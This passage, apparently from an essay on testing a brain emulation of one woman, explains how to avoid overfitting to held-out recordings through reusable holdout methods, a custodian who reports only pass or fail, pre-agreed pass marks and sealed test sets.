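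Dwork and colleagues proved that, if there are enough held-out cases and they are independent, then with high probability every answer given before the budget runs out is close to the truth, even if the analyst bases each question on earlier answers. The permitted number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided that the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of the number of cases.

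They then repeated the experiment with random labels, using a threshold of 0.04. The analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out cases, and the reported accuracy was within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

One person's recordings are far too few for the formal guarantee. Under the theorem's formula, the modellers would need about a million held-out trials to ask ten questions with a budget of one and be 95 per cent sure that the answers are within 0.1 of the truth. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and looser ones worked well in their experiment, but they still had 10,000 held-out cases. With 30 choices, a guessing emulation's score would differ from 0.5 by more than 0.04 over half the time, so a few questions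 could exhaust the budget. Varoquaux admires the method but also objects that it can't remove the uncertainty of a small sample.

Yes-or-no answers are more practical for small test sets. Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm, SparseValidate, gives only these answers and limits how many times one of them can occur. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes another method that gives only yes-or-no answers. If whoever holds the woman's recordings replies only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, a series of failures gives the builders nothing to tune to. An emulation that chooses at random is then at most ten times as likely to pass within ten attempts as in one.

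To keep that total below 5 per cent, the pass mark on 30 choices has to rise from 20 to 23. This also makes the test harder for good emulations. One that would match 75 per cent of the woman's choices in the long run has an 89 per cent chance of reaching 20 but only a 51 per cent chance of reaching 23, so builders should ask for few attempts.

### Rules for a custodian

A custodian who doesn't work for the builders should keep the held-out recordings, as the organisers of the 2009 spike-prediction competition did. The woman's custodian could give the builders the pictures and offers she saw, receive the frozen emulation's responses, and reply only with "pass" or "fail". Varoquaux mentions a related safeguard in clinical trials, where the statistician often can't see some of the labels.

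The custodian and the builders should agree on the pass marks before any testing. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that it is unclear which scores are adequate. They also recommend checking whether a test gives consistent results, for example by comparing scores on its two halves. The natural scale for judging the emulation's scores is how well one of the woman's own sessions predicts another, for example a correlation of 0.7.

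An emulation could do better than that, because the modellers can run it many times and average out its noise. If her tastes are stable and both recordings are equally noisy, a perfect emulation averaged this way would reach $\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.84. The agreement should therefore specify whether the pass mark applies to a single run or to an average.

It should also specify in advance which tests the emulation must pass and how many of the others it may fail. An emulation with an 89 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only about a one in three chance of passing all of them, so requiring it to pass every test would reject most good emulations. But if the builders could decide afterwards which failures to excuse, the pass marks would mean very little.

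The custodian should log the emulation version and result for every test, including attempts the builders later abandoned. A family shown one successful test would want to know if nineteen earlier tests had failed.

At least one set of recordings should stay sealed until the builders have finished, and the custodian should open it only once. The builders can use the other held-out recordings to look for faults, though repeated use will make those recordings less independent as a test. Varoquaux examined a public contest with a similar structure, in which entrants tried to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans. It used 86 people's scans for training, 30 for a public test and 28 for a private one. The entrants' scores on the two tests commonly differed by up to about 15 percentage points. With so few people, chance could explain much of this difference, so a sealed set also has to be large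 enough to limit the effect of chance.

If the emulation fails on the sealed set, the builders will need fresh recordings to test the repaired version. They could divide the sealed recordings into two or three parts in advance and open a new part after each major revision, but each result would then be less precise.

### New recordings from a living person

Keeping test data independent is much easier when the original person is still alive. Jianfeng Feng's Digital Brain came from scans that left him unharmed, so Lu and colleagues could freeze the model and then scan him again with new pictures. The model couldn't have been calibrated to those recordings, because they didn't exist when it was frozen. The modellers could also choose the new trials to distinguish rival models, such as two that differ only in the effect of hunger. If they reused one test set so often that it was no longer independent,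 they could record another, although they should do so fairly soon, before his tastes had time to change.

An emulation based on a synapse-level map doesn't allow this, because the mapping destroys the brain. Live Science compares the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The modellers therefore have to divide the recordings while the woman is alive, preferably before the first session. She can help by telling them which of her motives matter most to her, so they can record more trials of those. The custodian can seal each test session as soon as it ends, before anyone uses it to choose brain regions or adjust the forward model. If the modellers then notice that they have no recordings from before breakfast, she can still come in one morning to provide them.

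If someone died without such a plan, the modellers can only divide the recordings that already exist. The custodian should find out who has analysed each one, since earlier work may have influenced the emulation's design, and seal some of those that nobody has used. Sometimes no good division exists. If the person was hungry in only one session, for example, the modellers need that session both to set the effect of hunger and to test it. Splitting it would help little, because both halves would share whatever else was unusual about that day. The modellers would probably do best to calibrate on the whole session and tell the family that they have not tested the emulation's appetite.
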